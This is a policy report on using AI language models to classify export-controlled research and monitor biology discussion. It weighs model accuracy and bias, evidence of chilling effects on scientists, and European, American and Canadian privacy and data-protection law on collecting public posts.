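Smith and colleagues report that public chatbots often misclassify products even when a user gives them the law and the lists. The lists contain nested conditions and exceptions that the models fail to follow consistently. The chatbots sometimes classify harmless items as controlled and sometimes miss controlled ones. Smith and colleagues give no error rate.

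Alotaibi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, two models from 2024, 50 descriptions of British research projects in engineering and the physical sciences and asked whether export controls would apply. They then compared the models' answers with the judgement of a university compliance officer.

| Model and instructions | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple question | 73% | 59% | 83% |
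| GPT-4o, compliance officer's steps | 86% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3, simple question | 70% | 55% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3, compliance officer's steps | 84% | 71% | 94% |

Giving the models the British control list hardly changed their accuracy, but giving them the sequence of questions a compliance officer would ask improved it much more. The researchers developed these instructions partly from the models' mistakes on the same projects, so the best results probably overstate the models' accuracy.

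The best percentages fit a set of 43 projects, the number left after excluding the seven that the officer found ambiguous. If that is the right set, 16 projects were controlled, and GPT-4o caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged four of the other 27. Its precision of 78 per cent depends on more than a third of the projects being controlled. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would produce about 17 false flags for every correct one.

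In one test, the researchers took a project that both models had classed as uncontrolled and added a partner without changing the research. Both models kept their answer when the partner was the University of Amsterdam but changed it to "controlled" when it was King Saud University in Saudi Arabia. An export officer may legitimately consider where information is going, but the models' reasons included possible military use, which nothing in the description supported. A model that screened papers with the authors' affiliations attached might similarly treat scientists from some countries as more suspicious.

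The models also had to give confidence scores for ambiguous projects. GPT-4o's average score ranged from 82 to 92 per cent. This steadiness looks more like a weakness than the strength Alotaibi and colleagues consider it to be. If a model is nearly certain about cases that an expert could not decide, its confidence scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check.

Customs tariffs are another comparison, although they concern import duties rather than security. *ATLAS* (2025) tested models on the ten-digit codes assigned in 200 American customs rulings. GPT-5 got all ten digits right for 50 rulings and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 27. Both models are now well behind the best available.

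Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, did better in a small trial of classifying goods under American export-control categories. According to *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the model combined different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and recognised a controlled computer part from a photograph. The institute called the results promising but published no error rate, and noted that the model sometimes relied on hints in the questions. It recommends that the US Commerce Department run a proper pilot with realistic documents and unusual items.

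The brief also explains why having people review the software's classifications may save no time. The institute considers no classification error acceptable, and checking an answer takes as much work as producing one, so the software is useful only if it is at least as reliable as an official. In monitoring, by contrast, reviewers would save time by reading only the texts the software flagged, but they would never see those it wrongly passed over.

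Mistakes matter much less in some uses. Many countries offer general licences, which let exporters make routine shipments without applying each time, but small firms often don't realise that they qualify. AI could identify applications that a general licence would cover, and an official who disagreed would process them as usual. Some companies have also built tools that ask researchers a series of questions and pass difficult cases to compliance staff. These tools can collect facts that no document contains.

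### Declarations, applications and public posts

An exporter applying for a licence must name the item, the recipient and the intended use. If the answers are incomplete, the licensing officer can delay the decision until the applicant completes them. Applicants sometimes submit false documents, but investigators can then test the claims in them. The table compares the licensing officer's position with those of the other readers.

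| Reader | Starting point | What the reader can check it against | What the reader can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspector | A state's declaration | Measurements, samples, satellite images and published papers | An explanation and a visit |
| Licensing officer | An application | Control lists, the buyer's documents and intelligence reports | Answers before the item leaves |
| Trade analyst | One country's customs totals | The other country's totals | Nothing |
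| Monitor of biological discussion | A public text | Other public texts | Nothing |

Biology's closest equivalent to a nuclear declaration is the annual BWC report, which covers subjects such as laboratories, vaccine production and biodefence work. An analyst could compare a paper from a military laboratory with the report its government submitted. The paper would need less explanation if the report described the laboratory, but if not, the analyst would have the kind of question the IAEA asks.

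But unlike nuclear declarations, BWC reports are not binding. The government would not have to answer the question, and inspectors could not visit to check.

An individual who asks about a toxin on a forum has not declared a laboratory or applied for a licence, so a reviewer has no statement of purpose to test.

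## Chilling effects on scientists and open discussion

Monitoring may change what forum users do even if the monitor can't question them. Students who think somebody is keeping a record of their questions about toxins may stop asking them, and a virologist may choose a safer-sounding project. Social scientists call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, reading or research because they fear being watched or punished.

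The chilling-effect argument against monitoring biology has four steps: people learn that somebody is monitoring them, some of them then avoid lawful topics, science and safety lose a great deal as a result, and that loss outweighs the benefit of whatever the monitoring catches. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers would have to count what people decided not to write. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who gave the theory an early classic statement in 1978, thought its assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable", according to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). American judges have also been sceptical, and have rejected lawsuits based on fear alone.

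### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about mass internet surveillance that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Millions of people learned of the surveillance at about the same time, so researchers could compare behavior before and after.

Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, and counted their views each month from January 2012 to August 2014. They drew over 81 million views in all. He then fitted this equation:

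views in month t = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + b3 × (months since June 2013) + error

Here b1 is the trend before the disclosures, b2 is the jump or drop when they appeared, and b3 is the change in trend afterwards. Penney also ran the analysis on articles that should not have worried anybody, such as ones about government agencies and public infrastructure.

| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
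|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism-related subjects | 34% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | 24% |
| 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney excluded the Hamas article from most of the analysis because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other articles were rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Since Wikipedia's total traffic fell by 15 per cent that June, Penney attributed only the remaining ten percentage points or so of the drop to surveillance.

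The domestic-security articles make even that figure uncertain. Penney called their 19 per cent fall statistically insignificant, although it met the usual threshold for significance in his results. The fall shrank to 7 per cent after he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, while the fall for the sensitive articles stayed at 25 per cent. The gap between the two groups is 7 points without the correction and 18 with it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also explain some of the drop, because it probably led many people to read about terrorism and their interest may have faded by the summer.

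Penney also asked 415 people, recruited online, how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. On a scale from one (very unlikely) to five (very likely), the average across subjects was 2.62. For biological weapons it was 3.18, just above the midpoint.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's figures for 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored the terms for sensitivity, and Penney reports that searches for the sensitive ones fell by about 5 per cent. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker acknowledged many reasons to expect no effect, so even a small one is interesting.

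Neither study could follow individuals, so nobody knows whether the missing readers lost interest, found the same information elsewhere or were afraid. Together, though, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful reading. The surveillance had been going on for years before June 2013, so these people were reacting to the publicity. A secret monitoring system would have no chilling effect until someone exposed it. The treaty schemes that give states notice and a right of reply would have to be public, so any chilling effect would begin when they were announced.

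### Scientists with colleagues in China

The strongest evidence of chilling effects on scientists comes from the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice launched in 2018 to stop the theft of trade secrets and technology. Many of its cases against academics turned out to concern something else, usually a failure to declare ties with Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen.

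One of them was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. The department formally ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

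These figures are probably too high. The researchers had no list of all such scientists to sample at random, and they warned that frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of respondents mentioned government investigations and 65 per cent mentioned anti-Asian violence, which had risen during the pandemic.

Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 per cent thought that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. A monitoring system that produces many false flags would give people a similar reason to worry, if a flag could lead to an investigation.

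Measured output is better evidence than surveys, because what people say can differ from what they do. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which in 2018 began asking universities about undeclared foreign funding. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

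After 2018 the first group's publications in biomedical journals fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, and citations of that work fell by about 10 per cent. The fall began in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

By July 2021 the NIH inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and the affected group included more than 160 others for each of them. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, so people were evidently affected even without seeing a colleague under investigation, although lost funding and lost access to Chinese students and laboratories also caused some of the damage. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese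 institutions. Several had changed their research direction.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, measured these changes of direction across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries. To detect a change of topic, they compared the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those cited in the earlier ones.

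From 2019 the first group moved further from its old topics than the second did. It also received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. Many of its scientists had moved before winning any new grant, which suggests that new funding wasn't their only reason. Changing topic made up for some of the lost funding, but not for scientists in politically sensitive fields, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second.

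This is the best evidence that scientists abandon lawful topics under scrutiny. It does not show that monitoring alone would have the same effect, because these scientists faced prosecutors and the loss of their grants. Some had also broken disclosure rules that a funder is entitled to enforce.

The benefits of the campaign are disputed. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that it had uncovered too little illegal activity to justify the expense and heartache. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of NIH in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

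### The cost of rules on dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress placed biologists under another kind of scrutiny. It required American laboratories to register their stocks of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, control access to them, and submit staff to security checks. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied how research on two of these agents changed, using an unregulated bacterium as a control. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding.

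| Research subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Control bacterium, outside the rules | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

After adjusting for the control, the cost per paper rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and about 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse doubted that the rules explained the whole increase. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories had become more expensive, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Budgets had also jumped after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may take years to turn it into papers.

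Most of the extra cost the rules caused was for compliance. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that getting clearance for the army's highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months just to start training. Her group had also waited nine months for a virus sample from Germany. Delays like these are a loss to science, but they come from paperwork and can happen even if no one is afraid.

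Scientists did not abandon the field either. The number of papers rose, new authors arrived, and more institutions took part, although many of the newcomers soon left. Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, told Grant that the rules had inhibited collaboration with foreign scientists, but the published results were more mixed. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. For anthrax, they decreased only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decrease looks most like a chilling effect, because those scientists had the least to do with the controls on live stocks, but the study could not establish the cause.

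Some scientists had reason to fear punishment for a mistake. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tomas Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student who kept some old tissue specimens contaminated with anthrax when his professor told him to clear out a freezer. Federal prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession of a dangerous agent, although his supervisors explained that students routinely saved such material.

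In a later survey of researchers who worked with listed agents, 93.4 per cent thought the government should regulate these agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

Laboratories reported no thefts of the listed agents between 2004 and 2010, according to Morse. The rules may have deterred theft, or it may be that nobody wanted to steal the agents.

### New limits and new surveys

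The US order of May 2025 on risky pathogen research, and the policy that replaced it in July 2026, are a newer test of chilling effects. A chilling effect occurs when scientists drop work that is close to what the rules restrict but still allowed, perhaps because they can't tell where the line is. This is different from NIH suspending a scientist's grant, which stops the work directly. Critics expected a chilling effect from the 2025 order. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argued that the order's terms were broad enough to stop a school biology class.

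The effect of the new rules would be hard to separate from a decline that began before them. The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* had already reported that suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 was drying up funding for scientists who collect or alter dangerous pathogens.

Recent surveys suggest a wider unease among American scientists. In the *2025 july survey* on federal policies, almost half of the respondents reported a chilling effect and 79 per cent reported more stress. But the policies included funding cuts and mass dismissals, and upset people may be more likely to fill in such a survey. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes a 2026 survey in which over two-thirds reported more stress at work, but most had not changed their efforts to win federal grants. The scientists who told Xie and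 colleagues that they wanted to avoid applying may therefore not all have done so.

There is less evidence about the topics scientists choose. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), based on 4,003 responses, noted that data were scarce on how recent policies had affected individual research agendas.

Foreign scholars face the most direct monitoring of what they post. In June 2025 the US State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public. If applicants respond by deleting old political posts or not writing new ones, the effect is hard to measure because few traces remain. An effect on discussion of biology would be even harder to detect, because most of these scholars have more reason to worry about their political opinions than about their questions on toxins.

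### An artist and some community laboratories

Amateur biologists have less protection than university scientists because they have no safety committee to vouch for them and no employer to pay for a lawyer. American authorities have dealt with them in two very different ways.

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist who taught at the University at Buffalo, called emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. The responders noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria, which Kurtz used in art about biotechnology. FBI agents detained him and searched the house, and the government began a bioterrorism investigation. His wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria were harmless.

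Prosecutors then charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud over how he had acquired the bacteria. They also charged Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had ordered the bacteria for him. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in April 2008, nearly four years after the emergency call.

The responders had some reason to examine a home laboratory in a house where someone had just died. The harm came from what the authorities did after the first tests found nothing dangerous. Artists and scientists protested and raised money for Kurtz's defence, so the case did not silence everyone, but amateurs learned from it that an investigation might continue even if their work was harmless.

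From about 2009 the FBI tried another approach with amateur biologists, who were setting up community laboratories where members share equipment and training. Agents who specialised in weapons of mass destruction went to their meetings, sponsored workshops, and encouraged members to call a local agent if something worried them. In 2012 the bureau brought amateur biologists from several countries to a meeting in California.

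Some amateurs welcomed the contact because they wanted the police to know who they were before anything went wrong. Others, especially in Europe, remained suspicious. Outreach can itself have a chilling effect, because a friendly agent can still open an investigation and members who have agreed to report worrying behaviour may start watching one another.

An agent who knows a laboratory can ask what an odd-looking project is for, which is an advantage over reading posts. Morse describes a case that shows how much a conversation can reveal. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a commercial collection. When he phoned to complain about the delay, he described the experiments he had in mind. The staff became suspicious and alerted health officials, and police recovered the vials unopened.

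Harris, who had plague in his car, pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Prosecutors later brought the same charge, among others, against Kurtz, an artist whose bacteria were harmless.

### Papers, persons and intended restraint

Defenders of document screening can reply that most of this evidence comes from different situations. People looking up terrorism on Wikipedia thought their reading was private, and scientists with Chinese colleagues feared prosecution. Someone who posts a preprint wants strangers to read it and knows that the server will check it first. Microbiologists still submit papers to journals that screen every manuscript for possible misuse.

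This is a good reply as long as the screening looks only at the text and the worst outcome is a letter from an editor. It is weaker when the results go to the police or a foreign ministry, or when an operator sorts them by author. A system that treated some nationalities as more suspicious, as the language models did when researchers added a Saudi partner to a harmless project, would soon become known for it among the scientists affected.

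Forum posts are less public than papers but more public than private reading. Anyone can see them, but most people who post are writing for a few fellow enthusiasts and might be surprised to learn that a government analyst had scored the thread. They may see little difference between screening a document and monitoring a person, since the obvious way to check a worrying post is to read the author's other posts.

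Another reply is that monitoring is meant to encourage some restraint. Editors, funders and governments want biologists to pause before they publish a detail that would help someone cause harm. Few people would call it a loss that the 2014 botulinum papers left out gene sequences.

Fear does not reliably lead scientists to avoid only the hazardous details. Jia and colleagues found that the damage spread across institutions and fields, "not just those related to national security". Li and colleagues found the largest losses in sensitive fields, but even there scientists had changed topic because of whom they had worked with, regardless of the content of their research. Monitoring that worked as intended would lead authors to remove a few dangerous details and go on studying the same diseases, whereas a chilling effect would lead them to leave the subject.

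Vague rules make the second outcome more likely. Schauer's version of the theory depends on uncertainty about the law, because people who don't know where the boundary is stay well away from it. Even specialists can disagree about what the US policy of July 2026 covers, and a cautious student would be even less sure which questions might attract attention.

### When discussion moves elsewhere

Some people who stop posting in public will keep talking in private groups, and colleagues outside those groups will no longer learn from the exchange. A beginner who asks an unsafe question in an open forum often gets a blunt correction from someone experienced, and anyone who later searches for the same thing can read it. A beginner who knows nobody in the field has no private group to join.

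When people stop posting openly, the monitors also have less text to read. If a government announced that it was reading a forum and flags then fell by half, the monitors could not tell whether people had become more careful about dangerous work or had moved the discussion elsewhere.

Monitoring may also reduce tips to the authorities, because forum members who see the police as eavesdroppers may be less willing to call them when someone there reveals a plan.

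Monitoring could cancel its own benefit by making forum members less willing to report what they see. Suppose, as an invented example, that over ten years ten people post real signs of dangerous work on open forums, and that other members would report four of them. Software finds two that nobody would have reported. If the monitoring makes members half as willing to report, they report two instead of four, and the authorities still hear about only four cases. They also have to pay for reviewers and deal with false flags.

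## Privacy and data-protection law for public posts and papers

In Europe and North America, the law generally allows anyone, including officials, to read public posts. Legal limits begin when an organisation stores the posts, links them to a person or acts on them. These limits vary with the country and with who runs the monitoring software.

Suppose a government agency scans a public science forum. Its software gives every post that mentions a pathogen a score from zero to five, and saves the post, the score and the author's name for five years. A student asks, under her own name, how a certain toxin works. Her post scores four, so an analyst looks up everything else she has written, finds nothing alarming and does not delete the file.

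A European court would ask whether the agency needed the file and whether a clear law set limits on it, while an American court would probably start by asking whether the student had suffered any harm that entitled her to sue.

### Files on public behaviour

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects private life. A state that interferes with someone's private life must show that the interference was allowed by a clear law, had a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and was necessary, which judges take to mean proportionate to the aim.

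In 2000 the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can belong to private life once the authorities systematically collect it and keep it in files. The case concerned Aurel Rotaru, a Romanian lawyer whom the communist authorities had jailed after he wrote two letters as a student in 1946 protesting against the loss of free expression. Decades later the Romanian intelligence service still had a file on him, which listed him as a former member of a far-right movement because the service had confused him with someone of the same name. Romania lost because its law did not limit what the service could record, about whom, or for how long.

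The court applies the same principle to files that cover only a person's professional activities. A security service that kept a dossier of a virologist's papers couldn't defend it just by pointing out that all the papers were published.

In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), five people complained about what the Swedish security police had stored on them. The judges accepted one entry, about bomb threats against one of the five. They rejected the others, including entries on a man's attendance at a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967 and two men's membership of a small communist party. They saw no good reason to keep even an allegation that a man had advocated violent resistance to the police in 1969, more than thirty years later.

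The ruling closest to online monitoring is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, from 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on Telegram, identified him by facial recognition, and arrested him on the underground some days later. A Russian court convicted him of demonstrating without giving notice. The European Court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, because the police had used a highly intrusive technology against a peaceful protester over a minor offence.

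*Glukhin* leaves open how the court would treat software that only reads text. *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* notes that the judges counted the storing of Telegram screenshots as part of the interference, but they considered it together with the facial recognition.

Under these rulings, the agency has almost certainly interfered with the student's private life by storing and scoring her posts under her name. Preventing a biological attack is plainly a legitimate aim, but the agency would have difficulty showing that the interference was necessary. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police could use GPS to track a man they suspected of involvement in bomb attacks. Those officers already had a suspect, whereas the agency has one ordinary question from a student it has already looked into. It could much more easily justify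 keeping a post that threatened to release a disease.

The British Home Office's code on covert surveillance makes a similar distinction. Officers can look at public web pages, but they may need formal authorisation if they plan to return repeatedly to one person's pages and record what they find. An analyst who followed the code could read the student's question freely, but might need authorisation before working through her old posts.

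### Public data under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers most organisations outside policing and national security. It protects any information about an identifiable person and has no general exemption for information that is already public. A post written under a pseudonym is still covered if somebody could reasonably work out who wrote it.

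An operator needs one of six legal bases to handle such data. Consent is one, but asking millions of authors for it is impractical. A public body would normally rely on a task that a law has given it, so a health ministry with no such law could not start monitoring on its own initiative. A company or charity could claim a legitimate interest, but would have to weigh it against the authors' interests. People who post on a forum probably don't expect a stranger to score them for danger, which counts against the operator.

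Regulators have punished companies that treated public data as free to take. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview AI 20 million euros. The American company had copied billions of photographs of faces from public web pages to build a search tool for police.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health, political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it ruled that people do not make data public merely by visiting a website, and that users must have clearly chosen to share the data with an unlimited number of people. In 2024 it ruled that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Facebook to process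 other data on the subject.

Most posts about pathogens are not sensitive data, but a technician who writes that he caught an infection at work has disclosed something about his health. If he adds that his sister caught it too, he has disclosed health information that she did not make public herself. The exception for data that people make public themselves removes only the extra prohibition on processing sensitive data, so the operator still needs one of the six legal bases.

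The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A group that sent danger scores to a research funder could therefore be in breach if the funder nearly always followed them, even if a person signed the rejection letters.

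Scientific researchers have more freedom to reuse data collected for another purpose, and they need not contact every author if that would take disproportionate effort. National laws can also restrict people's rights to see or correct their data, or to object to its use in research. In return, researchers must collect no more than they need and replace names with codes where the study allows it. The restrictions on people's rights do not cover any other purpose the data also serve. A university group could count how many posts discuss a toxin, but it would lose much of this freedom if it gave the police a list of the people who wrote them.

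### Police databases and the AI Act

A separate EU directive governs how police process personal data. Police need a law that gives them the task, and the processing must be necessary for that task, but they do not need consent or a balancing of interests. They may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

The directive requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and other people, and between facts and personal assessments. The student is not a suspect, and her score of four is an assessment, so a database that ranked her among people who had made threats, without marking these differences, would probably breach both requirements. Police may refuse to tell someone what they hold if the answer would harm an investigation, but the person can then ask the data-protection authority to check the file for them.

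Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether somebody will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means evaluating a person through automated processing of personal data. A personal risk rating that combined one person's posts over a year would come much closer to what the Act prohibits than a score for the technical content of a single post, which doesn't predict a crime. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when they already have objective facts linking that person to it, such as an explicit threat.

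Because the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could argue that its system is exempt if an analyst looks at each rating. It isn't clear how thorough that review has to be. A reviewer who approves hundreds of ratings a day adds little to the software's judgement.

Police profiling tools that fall outside the ban usually count as high-risk under the Act, so their makers and users will have to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and arrange human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including these police tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Today, a police force that bought a system to monitor online discussion for signs of dangerous biological work would have to respect the ban, but could run the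 system for a year before the high-risk duties began.

### American law on reading and keeping posts

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and some state privacy laws exclude public information. California's, for example, does not cover information that people have lawfully made available to the general public themselves.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since 1967 courts have asked whether the government intruded on something a person reasonably expected to keep private. They have generally found that people have no such expectation about a post anyone can read, so the agency would not need a warrant to read the student's question.

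Lawyers for someone whose posts were monitored might cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which investigators had obtained months of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, although he had moved about in public and his phone company already had the records. It reasoned in part that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than any single trip. By analogy, years of posts might reveal someone's illnesses, politics and friendships even if no single post did.

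The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter*. Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones near the building, and the justices held six to three that this was a search. The data covered only about two hours, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority wrote that "where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies", rejecting the government's argument that so short a period should not count.

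This probably doesn't help the student much, because she chose to publish her question, while the justices doubted that phone users really choose to hand over a record of their movements. The majority's refusal to set a minimum amount of data is also hard to reconcile with the idea that public posts become private once somebody collects enough of them.

*Chatrie* matters more for what an agency does after a flag. If the student had used a pseudonym, the agency might have asked the forum for her connection records or asked a search company who had looked up the toxin. NC Criminal Law suggested that the ruling may affect warrants for search terms and that it seriously weakens the older doctrine that people lose protection for information they give to a company.

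The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from maintaining any "record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees, or the record is pertinent to an authorised law-enforcement activity. Asking how a toxin works is protected speech, so an agency would need one of these exceptions to record such a question. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student on a visa could not rely on it.

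Courts disagree about how long the law-enforcement exception lasts. In 2004 the FBI wrote a threat assessment of the people who ran the website Antiwar.com. The FBI's San Francisco office declined to investigate, but the bureau kept the assessment. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019) a federal appeals court in California ruled that an agency needs a law-enforcement reason to keep such a record as well as to create it, and ordered the bureau to delete the assessment. In 1996 an appeals court in Washington had ruled that an agency could keep a record that was pertinent when it was made. The student, whom an analyst has already cleared, could expect to win a suit to delete the record in San Francisco but might lose one in Washington.

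### Who can sue

A person suing in an American court must show a real injury before the court will consider a constitutional claim. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged a US Army programme that collected information on civilian protest, largely from newspapers and public meetings, and stored some of it on computers. They argued that the programme discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four because the activists had not shown a specific harm, or the threat of one, beyond their own sense of being discouraged.

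The government relied on *Laird* in a current case about automated monitoring. Unions of car workers, teachers and communications workers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials use AI to monitor the posts of foreigners living lawfully in the country for views the government dislikes, and threaten them with immigration enforcement. The government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026) argues that the unions have no standing to sue. The unions' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Hasan, Poirot and colleagues, 2026) replies that the unions' members faced coercive threats and gave up speaking as a result.

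On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let a lawsuit by unions over the Trump administration's alleged social media surveillance proceed, according to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that represents the unions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* records a finding that the unions could sue for themselves and for their members. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, called the decision the unions' first major ruling. Hellerstein has not yet decided whether the alleged programme exists in the form the unions describe, or whether it is lawful.

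The student is in a weaker position than the unions. Nobody has threatened her, and if she only feared that the agency had scored her post, a judge would probably treat her like the activists in *Laird*. That could change if the police questioned her or the government refused her a visa. Under American law, a monitoring programme therefore becomes easier to challenge once officials act on its flags, and one that only builds up files may escape constitutional review.

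### What Canada's regulator found

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024) describes in unusual detail how a police force used such tools. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, began the project in 2016, after a review found that its officers could not make use of the large volume of social media posts during a 2014 attack that killed three of them.

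The commissioner found no breach in the force's use of Social Studio, a marketing tool for searching social media. The problem was Babel X, a service for security agencies that searched public posts and also gave customers access to other companies' databases. Those databases held location data from phones and material from the dark web (sites reachable only with special software).

The RCMP described all of this information as publicly available. The commissioner disagreed, because Canadian law lets companies collect personal information without consent only if it falls into a few defined categories. These include telephone directories from which people can remove themselves, but the commissioner had repeatedly found that they do not include social media profiles. Information can therefore be publicly accessible without being "publicly available" in the legal sense. The commissioner also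 held that the police may not buy information that a supplier collected illegally.

The force argued that it collected nothing from Babel X, because an officer who found a post there would open a separate window and copy it from the original site. The commissioner rejected this argument because the officer would not have known to look for the post without Babel X.

The force checked its suppliers superficially, reviewing the privacy policies of dozens of data sources with a yes-or-no checklist and recording no risks for any of them. Yet one supplier stated on its website that an estimated 60 per cent of its data came from sources that required a login or similar access. Babel Street, the company behind Babel X, declined to answer the commissioner's questions about its sources, citing trade secrets.

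The commissioner accepted that police may use such tools in appropriate circumstances, but recommended that the RCMP stop collecting from sources behind logins until it had reviewed each one, and that it publish a description of its sources. The RCMP rejected both recommendations, though it agreed to publish a more general description. The commissioner could report this to Parliament but could not order the force to comply.

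The same problem would arise with biology forums. An agency that bought a ready-made feed might receive posts from an open forum mixed with posts from a members-only group, and its analysts might be unable to tell them apart. They might not know, for example, that the student asked her question publicly but sent a reply inside a closed group.

### What platforms allow

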